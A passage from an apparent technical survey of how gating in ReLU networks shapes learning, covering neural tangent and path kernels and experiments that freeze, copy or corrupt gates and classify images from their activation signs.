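It uses the gradient with respect to the weights instead of the inputs, written ∇f(x), which has one entry per weight. Suppose the output for x′ is too low by an amount e. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error changes each weight by the learning rate times e times that weight's entry in ∇f(x′). The effect on the output for x is then, for a small step:

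change in f(x) ≈ learning rate · e · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel. With the example network's weights, K is 165 for a with itself, 69 for b with itself and 62 for a with b. If the correct output for b were 7 instead of 6, one training step on b at a learning rate of 0.001 would raise b's output by about 0.069 and a's by about 0.062. Training on b changes a's output almost as much as b's because every unit that is on for b is also on for a.

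K normally changes during training, since the gradients depend on the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, K is the same for every random initialization and stays constant throughout training. Their proof assumes a smoother activation function than ReLU, though they note that this assumption does not seem strictly necessary. A network in this limit learns like a kernel method. Apart from its random initial output, its prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples, and the data affect only the coefficients in that sum.

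### The theorem for fixed gates

Lakshminarayanan and Singh study the gates separately by using two networks of the same shape. The gating network is an ordinary ReLU network that determines which gates are on. The value network has its own weights and multiplies each pre-activation by the corresponding gate from the gating network. If training changes only the value network, each input's gates stay fixed, though they still differ between inputs.

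Their Theorem 5.1 concerns a fully connected value network with d layers of weights and w units per hidden layer. It assumes that every starting weight is +σ or −σ with equal probability, independently of the other weights and of the gates, and that σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√w. As w grows, the tangent kernel of the value network at the start of training approaches a constant times the neural path kernel:

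K(x, x′) → d · σ^(2(d−1)) · H(x, x′)

This follows from the path sum. With fixed gates, training changes the path weights but not the path features, so K(x, x′) is a sum over pairs of paths, one for each input. When both members of a pair are the same path, each of its d weights contributes the square of the product of the other d − 1 weights, which is σ^(2(d−1)) whatever their signs. When the paths differ, each nonzero term contains at least one weight that appears only once. That weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the term averages to zero. On average, then, each shared path contributes the same constant times the product of its path features for the two inputs.

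The average is exact at any width. With the example network's gates, d = 3 and random weights of ±1, K averages 90 for a with itself, 30 for b with itself and 24 for a with b, three times the path kernel's 30, 10 and 8. A single random draw comes close to the average only if the network is wide. The proof bounds the variance by a constant times d³/w, so if the depth doubles, the width must be eight times larger to keep the same bound.

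The gates can come from a network of finite width. Lakshminarayanan and Singh copy each gate many times, so the value network can become infinitely wide while the gating network stays the same. With σ rescaled to match, the limit still contains the original shared-path count. The theorem therefore applies to the gates of a trained network once they are frozen.

*Fixing the NTK* (Dwaraknath, Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) gives a formula for the simplest case, a single hidden layer whose gates are drawn at random, independently of the weights. Each gate is on for inputs on one side of a randomly oriented plane through the origin. If the angle between two inputs x and x′ is θ radians, a gate is on for both with probability (π − θ)/2π, and the tangent kernel is this probability times x · x′. The angle between a and b is about 37 degrees, so about 40% of the units in a wide layer would be on for both.

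### What follows for learning

The theorem describes the start of training, and earlier results on very wide networks, including those of Jacot and colleagues, extend it to the rest of training. With fixed gates, the trained network's predictions therefore depend on the gates only through the shared-path counts. If two inputs share no path, training on one has no effect on the prediction for the other. The order of the hidden layers doesn't matter, because each count is a product of one number per layer and is the same in any order.

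Depth makes different inputs more independent of one another. Lakshminarayanan and Singh show this with a pure memorization task in which every example has the same input, the number 1, but its own set of random gates. If each gate is on with probability 1/2, two examples have an average similarity of 1/2 to the power of the number of hidden layers, on a scale where an example's similarity to itself is 1. Under the average kernel for 200 examples, a network with one hidden layer corrects an error common to all the examples 201 times as fast as it corrects differences between them. With seven hidden layers, the ratio falls to about 2.6. Depth eventually stops helping because the actual path counts stray further from their average in deeper networks. At width 25, adding layers sped up training until the network had 8 layers of weights, then slowed it down. At width 500, adding layers sped up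 training until the network had 12.

Fixing the gates also limits how well a network can learn. Dwaraknath and colleagues show that, for one hidden layer, the tangent kernel is a mixture of simpler kernels, one for each way that a gate can divide the training examples. The proportions in the mixture do not depend on the correct answers, and a method that uses those answers to choose the proportions fits the training data at least as well. The theorem describes how a network learns with a given set of gates, but not how it might learn better ones. In Lakshminarayanan and Singh's image experiments, gates copied from a trained network gave clearly better accuracy than random gates.

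### Why an ordinary ReLU network breaks the assumption

In an ordinary ReLU network, the same weights determine both the gates and the path weights, so the two are not independent. For example, a unit with a single positive input is on only if the weight on that input is positive. Every active path through that unit then starts with a positive weight, so the signs no longer average out as they do in the proof.

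This changes the limit. For one hidden layer without biases and inputs of length 1, Jacot and colleagues' formula gives the ordinary ReLU network the same kernel as the fixed-gate network plus an extra term, sin θ/2π:

| Network | K(x, x′) when K(x, x) = 1 | At 37 degrees | At 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, independent gates | cos θ · (π − θ)/π | 0.64 | 0 |
| Ordinary ReLU | cos θ · (π − θ)/π + sin θ/2π | 0.73 | 0.16 |

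In the ordinary network, training on one input affects even a perpendicular one, while the neural path kernel predicts no effect. This difference comes from training the output weights. Dwaraknath and colleagues show that training only the hidden units' incoming weights gives a ReLU network the same limit as the network with separate gates.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh acknowledge that the assumption fails at initialization. They argue that gates barely change during training in very wide networks, and that independence is a natural choice once the gates are fixed. They also found no significant difference in accuracy between networks whose fixed random gates were independent of the starting weights and networks whose gates depended on them. Gates that barely change can be treated as fixed, but that doesn't make them independent of the starting weights, and similar accuracy doesn't mean the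 kernels are equal. The theorem is best read as an exact result about a simplified network that resembles a ReLU network.

Even without independence, a gradient step in any ReLU network can give two inputs different outputs only through their path features or a change of gates. If the features are nearly identical, very different outputs for the two inputs will be hard to learn. Lakshminarayanan and Singh express this as an upper bound on the slowest rate of learning, though the bound includes a factor that depends on the weights and could be large.

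At practical widths, the gates change during training. Lorik and colleagues hypothesize that the tangent kernel changes because these gate changes make paths active for different inputs.

### Convolutional and residual networks

The simple product formula holds only for fully connected networks. In a convolutional network, different input coordinates can start different numbers of shared paths, so each product x[i] · x′[i] needs its own path count. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) extend the theorem to convolutional networks that wrap around at the edges and average over all positions after the last convolution. The tangent kernel then approaches a constant times a sum over all shifts of x′, with the shared paths counted separately for each shift. Shifting either input therefore leaves the kernel unchanged. They call this rotational invariance, where rotation means shifting the input values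 in a circle rather than rotating an image.

In a residual network, skip connections bypass whole blocks of layers. Including or leaving out each of b such blocks gives 2^b smaller networks, or 1,024 for ten blocks. The tangent kernel approaches a weighted sum of these networks' path kernels. Half of the networks skip any given block, so two inputs that share no active units in that block can still share paths through the networks that skip it.

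Lakshminarayanan and Singh suggest that this explains an earlier observation that removing one layer from a trained residual network barely affects accuracy, while removing one from VGG reduces it dramatically. The sum makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because the theorem assumes fixed gates, whereas removing a layer from an ordinary network can flip gates in all the layers after it.

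### A different "path kernel"

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, uses the name "path kernel" for something else. The path in question is the route that the weights take during training, not a route through the network's units. Domingos's kernel adds up the tangent kernel along that route:

K_path(x, x′) = ∫ ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) dt

The theorem covers any differentiable model trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, whether or not it has gates. The final output for x is the model's initial output plus a weighted sum of the kernel's values between x and each training example. Domingos notes that the sum's coefficients depend on x, whereas in a standard kernel method they are the same for every new input. The kernel also depends on the whole course of training, so it cannot be computed from a trained network's gates alone.

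The two kernels agree up to a constant factor in one special case, a very wide value network with fixed gates that meets the conditions of Theorem 5.1. Its tangent kernel stays constant during training, so adding it up over time multiplies it by the length of training.

Domingos considers a smooth route a good approximation in practice because learning rates are usually small. But Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, measured the gradients along the route and found that practical step sizes introduce significant errors. Their version follows the weights along a straight line within each step, holding the training examples' gradients at their values from the start of the step while the new input's gradient varies. The sum exactly reproduces the output of a finite-width network trained with finite steps.

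## Experiments that freeze, copy or corrupt the gates

The fixed-gate theorem takes the gates as given. In an ordinary ReLU network, training changes the gates and the path weights together, so the trained network alone doesn't show which change improved its predictions. Researchers have tried to find out by giving the gates and the weights separate parameters, by copying gates from one network into another, and by corrupting the signs of units' outputs. The first of these studies attributed most of the improvement to the weights, but the next attributed most of it to the gates.

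### A unit with two weight vectors

Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, started from a single unit. The weights w of a ReLU unit do two jobs: they decide whether the unit is on, and they determine its output when it is. The gated linear unit, or GaLU, has a separate vector for each job:

GaLU(x) = w · x if u · x > 0, and 0 otherwise

When u = w, the unit is a ReLU. Otherwise, its output can jump when the gate switches. For example, with u = (1, −1) and w = (1, 1), the unit outputs 2.01 for the input (1.01, 1) and 0 for (0.99, 1). A ReLU unit's output cannot jump because its pre-activation is zero where its gate switches.

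Gradient descent cannot train u. A tiny change in u leaves the gate in the same state for almost every input, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. Fiat and colleagues therefore drew u at random, kept it fixed and trained only w. They describe gradient training as "only important for learning the linear weights". The gates of an ordinary ReLU network receive no gradient either. They change during training only because gradient descent adjusts the weights that set them.

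With one hidden layer and fixed gates, a GaLU network is a linear model whose input contains one copy of x per unit, multiplied by that unit's gate. Its best weights can therefore be found by ordinary linear regression. Fiat and colleagues proved that, ignoring constants and logarithms, m/d units are enough to memorize m random examples with d inputs each, while the best comparable theorem for ReLU networks required m²/d. For 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each, the GaLU theorem requires about 10 units and the ReLU theorem about 10,000. In experiments, ReLU networks need only slightly more than m/d units, which is closer to the GaLU result.

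They also proved that the best network with random gates does almost as well as the best ReLU network whose weights stay near their random starting values. Most theorems about very wide networks assume that weights stay this close. The gates then hardly change, so freezing them has little effect on performance.

Fiat and colleagues did not claim that the two kinds of network are equivalent. Their analysis covers one hidden layer and a single output, and they acknowledge that using one vector for both the gate and the linear part sometimes steers training in a better direction. According to Lakshminarayanan and Singh, another version of the work used MNIST and pictures of clothing to test whether ReLU networks succeed mainly because of the linear part. The ReLU network performed slightly better, and Fiat and colleagues proposed closing the gap with a search that replaces poor random gates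 with better ones.

### One network for the gates, another for the weights

Lakshminarayanan and Singh took the same separation to deep networks, using the gating network and value network from their theorem. They compared three versions of this pair with an ordinary ReLU network:

- Random gates: the gating network keeps its random starting weights, and only the value network trains.
- Gates learned separately: both networks train at once, from independent random starts.
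- Copied gates: the gating network is a trained ReLU network, now frozen, and the value network starts again from random weights.

Learning the gates separately has the same problem as in the GaLU, which is that the gradient through a hard gate is zero. This version therefore uses a smooth gate, 1/(1 + e^(−4z)), where z is the pre-activation. The gate's value is 0.12 at z = −0.5 and 0.88 at z = 0.5.

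The table gives test accuracy in percent. The convolutional networks (CNNs) classify CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and the pooled version averages each feature over the whole image before its final layers. The fully connected network classifies MNIST digits. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and Adam are two standard training procedures. Copying the gates closes part of the accuracy gap between random gates and the ordinary network, and the last column gives that share, calculated from the other columns.

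| Network and training | Random gates | Learned separately | Copied gates | Ordinary ReLU | Gap closed by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled CNN, Adam | 67.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 95% |
| Pooled CNN, SGD | 67.4 | 74.6 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 97% |
| Unpooled CNN, Adam | 64.9 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 86% |
| Unpooled CNN, SGD | 58.9 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 51% |
| Fully connected, Adam | 96.0 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 85% |
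| Fully connected, SGD | 95.9 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 63% |

In the pooled CNN, new weights trained on copied gates came within 0.6 points of the original network. Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that "almost all useful information is stored in the gates". The unpooled CNN trained with SGD fits that conclusion less well, since copying its gates recovered only about half the gap.

All of these networks, including those with random gates, fitted their training data almost perfectly, and they differed only on new images. This partly reconciles the two studies, because the GaLU result about network size concerns memorization, for which random gates are enough. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, trained weights with random gates score 67%, and learned gates add another 13 points. Readers will therefore credit the weights if they compare the results with guessing, but the gates if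 they compare them with random gates. The experiments omit the reverse test, which would keep a trained network's weights and learn new gates for them.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh then tested when in training the useful gates appear. They trained the pooled CNN for 60 passes through the data and copied its gates after every ten. The first copy gave 72% accuracy, and accuracy rose with each later copy, reaching 79.4% with the last. In a separate test on handwritten 4s and 7s, the neural path kernel of a fully connected network matched the correct labels more closely as training went on.

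Lakshminarayanan and Singh compared these figures with the 77.4% that Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had obtained from the kernel of an infinitely wide CNN, which learns no gates. Late gates did better than this kernel, while early gates and random gates in a finite-width network did worse. Finite width alone therefore cannot explain the advantage over the kernel, and the pair attribute it to gate learning. The comparison is loose, though, because the two groups used different set-ups. Arora and colleagues' own finite network scored 83.3%, three points above the ordinary ReLU network here.

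When the network that sets the gates and the network that supplies the weights train together, the tangent kernel is the sum of two parts, one from each network's weights. On 100 MNIST images, the two parts were similar in size.

### Value networks that never see the image

In the experiments so far, the value network received the image as well as the gates. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, took the image away and gave the value network an input of all ones. In some runs they also shuffled the gates between layers, so that the gates computed for one layer controlled another, in an order that stayed fixed through training and testing. The gates came from a trained network. Test accuracies were:

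| Network | Ordinary ReLU | Copied gates, image | Copied gates, all ones | Shuffled gates, image | Shuffled gates, all ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Four-layer CNN, CIFAR-10 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 |

Neither change lowered accuracy by more than half a point, and the path algebra explains why. With an input of all ones, each path feature is the product of the gates along the path, which still differs from image to image. Shuffling is harmless in theory because the number of shared paths doesn't depend on the order of the layers.

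With hard gates and a constant input, the value network outputs the same number everywhere in a linear region. Suppose it has the example network's weights and always receives (1, 1). With the gates of a = (2, 1) it outputs −2 + 7 = 5, and with the gates of b = (1, 2) it outputs 2 + 2 = 4. The input (4, 2) has the same gates as a, so it also gives 5, although the original network outputs 3 for a and 6 for (4, 2).

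So these value networks classified photographs about as well as before without information about where in its region an image lay. Losing that information matters less if nearly every image has its own activation pattern, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, because the pattern then already identifies the image.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues advise against looking for meaningful pictures in the value network's hidden layers, because a network fed with ones, with its layers in scrambled order, can hardly be building up visual features from edges to objects. That seems right for the value network, but it does not apply to an ordinary ReLU network, whose weights also have to compute the gates.

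### Gates computed without ReLUs

Even without the value network, the gating network is a deep ReLU network and as hard to understand as the original. In their 2021 paper, Lakshminarayanan and Singh tried to simplify it by removing its ReLUs. Each pre-activation in the gating network is then a weighted sum of pixels, and a gate is open when that sum is positive. They call the result a deep linearly gated network. Its value network can still be given a constant input without a significant drop in performance.

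The linearly gated networks were less accurate than ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with networks based on the VGG-16 and ResNet-110 architectures, they reached at least 83.78% of the ordinary networks' accuracy. If an ordinary network scored 70%, that minimum would be about 59%. When the gating network kept its ReLUs, the shortfall was about 3%. Good gates for these tasks evidently depend on earlier gates, and Lakshminarayanan and Singh leave open whether the ReLUs in a gating network are any easier to understand than an ordinary network.

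In one comparison, a value network stacked 16 layers of simple gates, each computed by applying a single linear step to the image. It scored about 10 points higher than an ensemble of 16 shallow ReLU networks. In the path sum, stacking multiplies gates from different layers along each path, while an ensemble only adds its members' outputs, which may explain the gap. Lakshminarayanan and Singh leave the question to future work.

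### What copying the gates hands over

Suppose we add ten units to the last hidden layer of a trained ten-class classifier, so that the gate of the k-th unit is on exactly when the classifier chooses class k. A value network that receives these gates can match the classifier's choices with one weight per class, whatever input the value network gets. The gates contain all the information required to do this, but the classifier's weights computed that information.

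The copied gates in the experiments are less extreme, but they come from the same kind of process. For every new photograph, the trained network must first run with all its weights, which were trained on the correct labels, to determine which gates are on. The value network then receives a gate pattern that already separates the classes to some degree, and learns to classify from it. The near-perfect recovery in the pooled CNN is good evidence that the original path weights are replaceable once the gates are known, but not that the gates could have been found without the original weights.

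The version with separately learned gates doesn't copy them from a trained classifier, and its 77.1% accuracy is well above the 67.1% for random gates. But its gating network also learns from the labels, through the gradient from the value network. In both versions, the claim that the knowledge is "in the gates" means that it is in the weights of the gating network. The drop in accuracy with linear gating roughly indicates how much those weights and their ReLUs contribute.

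### Corrupting signs and magnitudes

Another approach leaves a trained network's weights in place and corrupts its units' outputs during a prediction. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, write each unit's output as a sign times a magnitude:

h = S · M, where S is +1 or −1 and M = |h|

This works for ReLU and for tanh, GELU and SiLU, which are smooth activation functions whose output has the same sign as the pre-activation. An inactive ReLU unit counts as having sign −1 and magnitude 0. The signs of all units form the sign code, which for a ReLU network is the activation pattern with −1 in place of 0.

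They ran two interventions, each on a randomly chosen share of the units in every hidden layer:

- Sign flips: multiply the unit's output by −1 and let the consequences spread through the later layers.
- Magnitude replacement: record all the signs in a normal run first. Then replace the unit's magnitude with the absolute value of a random number from a standard normal distribution, and force every later layer to keep its recorded signs.

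Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about 10%, or chance, in feedforward networks on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with all four activation functions. Replacing every magnitude left the ResNets at 93–95%. The feedforward networks varied:

| Activation function | Points lost when noise replaces every magnitude | [φ(1) + φ(−1)] / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 36 | 0.50 |
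| GELU | about 34 | 0.34 |
| SiLU | about 32 | 0.23 |
| tanh | about 2 | 0 |

The last column contains Göring and colleagues' explanation. Tanh treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, so the average of its values at 1 and −1 is zero. The other three functions pass large positive values and suppress negative ones, and the sign code does not capture this asymmetry. The losses follow the same order as these averages, although their sizes are far from proportional. The formula may also cause some of the damage in ReLU networks. Read literally, it gives an inactive unit the sign −1 and a random magnitude, so the unit's output is negative, which is impossible for a ReLU.

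Göring and colleagues conclude that classification depends much more on signs than on magnitudes. However, their sign-flipping intervention lets errors spread, while their magnitude-replacement intervention restores the signs at every layer. They restore the signs because noisy magnitudes would otherwise flip signs in later layers, and the test would no longer isolate magnitudes. They argue that flipping a sign needs no such repair because m and −m have the same magnitude. They describe magnitude replacement as a "causal-mediation test" of what a network can still compute when its signs are held fixed, and leave aside whether it could recover those signs by itself.

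This argument is a fair defence of using magnitude replacement to test what clean signs are sufficient for, but a weaker defence of comparing the two drops in accuracy. A flip preserves the magnitude only at the flipped unit, and every later layer then computes wrong magnitudes as well as wrong signs. Even in a purely linear chain, flipping 20% of the signs at each layer leaves on average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the signal per layer, or about 5% after six layers. A matched comparison would either let the magnitude noise spread too, or restore the clean magnitudes after each round of flips.

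Full replacement also tests less of a feedforward network than it seems to. In the corrupted run, the last hidden layer sends the output layer its recorded signs multiplied by new noise, whatever the earlier layers compute. Those layers affect the output only through the clean run, where they helped determine the recorded signs, just as a trained gating network affects a value network only through the gates it supplies.

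For ReLU networks, flipping a sign is also a different operation from switching a gate. The unit u3 of the example network shows the difference:

| Change to u3 | Output for a (normally 3) | Output for b (normally 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the sign of its output | 8 | 6 |
| Switch its gate to the other state | 6 | 8 |

For a, u3 outputs 1. Flipping its sign gives −1, whereas closing the gate gives 0. For b, u3 outputs 0, which a flip leaves unchanged, whereas opening the gate lets the pre-activation of −1 through. So the flips don't change the outputs of a ReLU network's inactive units, and they give its active units values that never occur in normal operation. The collapse at 20% is evidence that the network cannot handle such values, but it does not measure how many wrong gates a ReLU network can tolerate.

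### When signs are enough

Göring and colleagues' second argument does not rely on random noise. In the last hidden layer, they replace each unit's magnitude with its average over the inputs that give that unit the same sign. For ReLU, an active unit then always outputs its average active value, and an inactive one outputs 0. This splits each class score exactly into a part that depends only on the signs and a remainder.

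The sign-only classifier can disagree with the full network only if the remainder outweighs the sign-only lead of the winning class over some rival. Let Z be that lead divided by the typical size of the remainder, taken for the rival where this ratio is smallest. With C classes, they prove:

share of inputs with a disagreement ≤ (C − 1) · average of 1/Z²

For ten classes and a Z of 10 on every input, the bound is 9%. In a wide layer, the leads from many units add up while their remainders partly cancel, so Z can grow with the square root of the width. Width alone did not produce a large Z in the experiments, which trained 360 feedforward SiLU networks on CIFAR-10. Networks with one hidden layer had a typical Z below 0.23 even with 4,096 units, while wide networks with 12 layers reached about 10.

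For tanh networks, Z stayed near 0.5, where the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Z can also be small for residual networks. In these cases Göring and colleagues rely on the interventions, so the asymmetry between them matters more.

### Pushing same-class gates apart

Göring and colleagues also changed the gates during training, by adding a penalty when two images of the same class turn on the same units. For each image, they list all the gates, using a smooth version that gradients can change, and scale the list to length 1. The penalty is the squared inner product of two images' lists, averaged over pairs from the same class. With hard gates, two images with no active units in common incur no penalty. If a and b belonged to the same class, they would incur a penalty of 0.6, because one has five active units, the other has three, and they share three: 3²/(5 · 3) = 0.6.

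The experiment used SiLU networks with eight hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on SVHN. An ordinary network scored about 83% on test images. With the penalty, the network still learned 97% of the training images, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%. Only 34% of each training image's five nearest neighbours by activation pattern belonged to the same class. ReLU and GELU networks also kept at least 97% training accuracy while their test accuracy dropped sharply. A penalty half as strong had a similar effect.

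This is roughly what we would expect from the fixed-gate theorem, since training on one image cannot help with another that shares none of its paths. Two images can agree in sign on exactly half of the units, so that their sign codes are unrelated, and still have a quarter of all units active in common. When Göring and colleagues penalized agreement in sign instead of shared active units, training either became unstable or left enough overlap for the network to keep some of its accuracy on new images. For networks with these activation functions, shared active units therefore seem to matter more than agreement in sign as such.

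Göring and colleagues describe the result as evidence that similar codes within a class are necessary for generalization, but grant that the penalty may also affect related properties. One such property could be the number of active units. The network has 8,192 gates and thousands of training images per class, so the images' active sets cannot all be separate, and turning on fewer units is one way to reduce the penalty. A control that pushed apart randomly chosen pairs with equal force would help distinguish the effect of losing class structure from that of general disruption. Tanh networks, for which the penalty used signs instead of gates, were partly resistant to it.

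### What "information in the gates" can mean

Information theory gives the phrase an exact meaning. The mutual information I(Y; T) is the average number of bits by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about Y. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applies it to three quantities: the class Y, a layer's activations T, and the region label Π, which is the activation pattern up to and including that layer. The central theorem is:

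I(Y; T) = I(Y; Π) + I(Y; T | Π) − I(Y; Π | T)

The first term on the right is the information the region alone gives about the class. The second is the information the activations add once the region is known. The third is the information the region adds once the activations are known, and it is subtracted because the activations alone don't contain it.

The example network can produce both extremes, with its output y as T. Each row of the table has two equally likely inputs, one from each of two classes. All quantities are in bits.

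| Inputs | Region alone | Added within the region | Lost from the output | Output alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (0.5, 1): different regions, both with output 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) and (4, 2): same region, outputs 3 and 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gates contain all the information about the class in the first row and none in the second, so whether gates or activations are more informative depends on the network and the data.

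Counting how often each class occurs in each region gives, in principle, an estimate of how much information the region label contains about the class. This fails when almost every example has a region to itself, because each region then contains a single class and the gates appear to determine the class perfectly, even in an untrained network. Standard statistical corrections do not solve the problem. Merging regions with nearly the same linear map helps in narrow networks, but it helped little with three hidden layers of 50 units, where almost every region had a distinct map.

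A control experiment in *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* shows that a high estimate of the gates' information about the class can be misleading. Networks trained on a two-dimensional, seven-class problem with randomly shuffled labels, which left no true class structure to learn. The gates of a network with three hidden layers of 25 units still held an estimated 2.433 of the possible 2.639 bits about the true class, although the network predicted that class only 15.9% of the time, barely above chance. Points of the same class lie close together in this problem, so any fine division of the plane will partly separate the classes. With five units per layer, shuffling the labels did lower the estimate, from 1.949 to 1.411 bits.

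According to the same paper, nearly every data point has its own region in convolutional and residual networks. If that holds for Lakshminarayanan and Singh's CNN, then random gates carry almost as many bits of information about which photograph is the input as trained gates do. Yet new weights reached 67.1% accuracy with random gates and 79.7% with trained gates. The advantage of trained gates must then be that weights fitted to the training images work better on new images. By the fixed-gate theorem, how well they work on new images depends, in wide networks, on which images share active paths.

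## Do similar inputs use similar subnetworks?

In trained image classifiers, pictures of the same class usually turn on similar sets of units, at least near the output. Researchers have measured this since 2014 and used it to search image collections, flag manipulated pictures and trace predictions back to training examples. But pictures of the same class tend to look alike, and that alone may explain why they turn on similar units.

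### Gate patterns that cluster by class

Srivastava and colleagues made most of their 2014 measurements on the last hidden layer, because they expected deeper layers to be more closely related to the task. In their MNIST plots, strings of 1,000 gate states clustered by digit, and some of the network's mistakes appeared as strings in the wrong cluster, such as 4s among the 9s. Earlier layers gave looser clusters. In an untrained network, the first hidden layer showed some structure, but the last showed none.

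They also tracked the gates during training. In the first few passes through the data, an average unit switched state for up to 20% of the images from one pass to the next. After about three passes this fell below 5% and kept falling, so most of the training adjusted the weights of subnetworks that were already largely settled. The small later changes may still matter, because in Lakshminarayanan and Singh's copying experiment, gates from the 60th pass gave better accuracy than gates from the tenth.

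Srivastava and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier to measure how well the gates alone predict the class. The classifier finds the training images whose gate strings are most similar to the test image's and takes a vote among their labels. For maxout and local winner-take-all networks, the string records which unit in each group had the largest value. The table gives the number of errors on the 10,000 test digits.

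| Network | Errors by the network | Errors by nearest neighbours on gates |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 161 | 158 |
| Local winner-take-all | 142 | 154 |
| Maxout | 116 | 131 |
| Convolutional maxout | 52 | 65 |

Nearest-neighbour classification using the gates worked less well on ImageNet. One network's top five predictions missed the correct class for 19.2% of images, compared with 29.2% for nearest neighbours on its gates. For a more accurate network, the figures were 13.5% and 20.4%. Srivastava and colleagues expected the gap to close as networks improved.

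The strings are also compact. At 4,096 bits per image, the strings for the whole ImageNet training set take up about half a gigabyte, so a search engine could use them to find similar pictures. Srivastava and colleagues compared them with DiffHash, a method that learns short codes from pairs of images marked as same-class or different-class. On a measure that rewards returning images of the right class early, the strings scored 58.3 for the top five results, slightly below DiffHash's 61.0, although they needed no separate training.

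### Classifying by signs alone

Göring and colleagues repeated the nearest-neighbour test in 2026 on a much larger collection of networks. Their classifier takes a vote among the 15 training images whose last-layer signs are closest to the test image's in Hamming distance. They call the absolute difference between the classifier's error rate and the network's the "sign gap".

They first compared 353 networks of varying width and depth, all trained on CIFAR-10 with the SiLU activation function. These were feedforward networks, ResNets and vision transformers, which use attention to process an image as a sequence of patches. In shallow or narrow networks the gap was substantial, so the magnitudes contained class information that the signs lacked. The gap shrank as networks grew, and fell below 0.03 (three percentage points) once they were both wide and deep enough.

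A second experiment covered 540 large networks across four activation functions, three datasets and five training-set sizes. In all of them, the sign classifier was close to the full network in accuracy. But in the transformers, the signs are those of the last block's output, which doesn't pass through an activation function, so they are not gates in the ReLU sense.

A smaller check on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, shows that size does not guarantee a small gap. It used 20,000 training images as possible neighbours and varied the number of votes from 1 to 20.

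| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Network accuracy | Sign classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 81.7% | 79.9–80.9% |
| 8 | 1,024 | 82.6% | 77.0–78.0% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 83.0% | 82.3–82.6% |

The second network lost about five points, more than a network a quarter as wide did. Göring and colleagues place the second network near the boundary between large and small gaps.

The sign gap also compares total error rates rather than individual predictions. Two classifiers that each get 20% of images wrong could agree on every image or disagree on as many as 40% of them. A gap near zero therefore doesn't mean that the signs reproduce the network's prediction for each image.

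Göring and colleagues also measured the share of an image's five nearest neighbours by signs that belonged to its own class. Across feedforward networks on SVHN, this share rose with test accuracy (rank correlation 0.83). However, the networks ranged from 4 to 1,024 units per layer, and larger size alone could have raised both. Their experiment that pushed same-class gates apart during training is stronger evidence of a link because it kept the architecture fixed.

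All these results concern the last hidden layer, where class structure is easiest to find. The output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so a good classifier needs them to differ between classes. Two photographs of dogs could have nearly identical gates in the last hidden layer but share few active paths if they turned on different units in the first.

### Similar pixels and similar activations

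Even a layer with random weights gives similar inputs similar gates. Without biases, two inputs get different states from a random gate only if the gate's plane passes between them, so the expected Hamming similarity depends only on the angle between them:

1 − angle/180°

For two inputs 37 degrees apart, like a and b in the example network, about 80% of the gates in a wide random layer would match, and for perpendicular inputs 50% would. The fraction of matching gates in an untrained first layer is therefore a noisy estimate of the angle between two images. This probably explains why Srivastava and colleagues found some structure in the gates before training.

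MNIST is a weak test because nearest neighbours on raw pixels already classify about 97% of its digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours on raw pixels classify well under half of the photographs correctly, while nearest neighbours on the gates of a trained maxout network classify 88.6% correctly. Pixel similarity cannot explain that accuracy, so training must have brought the gate patterns of each class closer together.

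Srivastava and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for judging whether gates add anything to ordinary activations. They ran the same nearest-neighbour method on three descriptions of each image, all from the last hidden layer of a maxout network. The pre-activations are the values before each group of units passes on its maximum. The figures are test errors in percent.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
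|---|---|---|
| Full network | 9.9 | 34.5 |
| Nearest neighbours, activations | 9.6 | 37.5 |
| Nearest neighbours, pre-activations | 10.1 | 41.4 |
| Nearest neighbours, gates | 11.4 | 43.6 |

The gates did worse than the activations by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 6.1 points on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. (The paper's losses of 1.25 and 2.26 points are relative to the pre-activations.) The gates are a good but lossy summary of the activations. Images of one class use similar subnetworks largely because the network represents them similarly, so the clustering is not a separate reason to prefer describing the network in terms of subnetworks.

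For a different comparison with activations, Göring and colleagues assigned each SVHN image to the class whose average activations were closest. This gave at most 60–70% accuracy when the same networks reached about 80%. They conclude that class structure is present in the signs before the activations of each class have collapsed towards a single point. That conclusion is fair, but the result doesn't show that signs are more informative than activations, because class averages work badly whenever a class forms several clusters. Nearest neighbours on the activations would not have that weakness.

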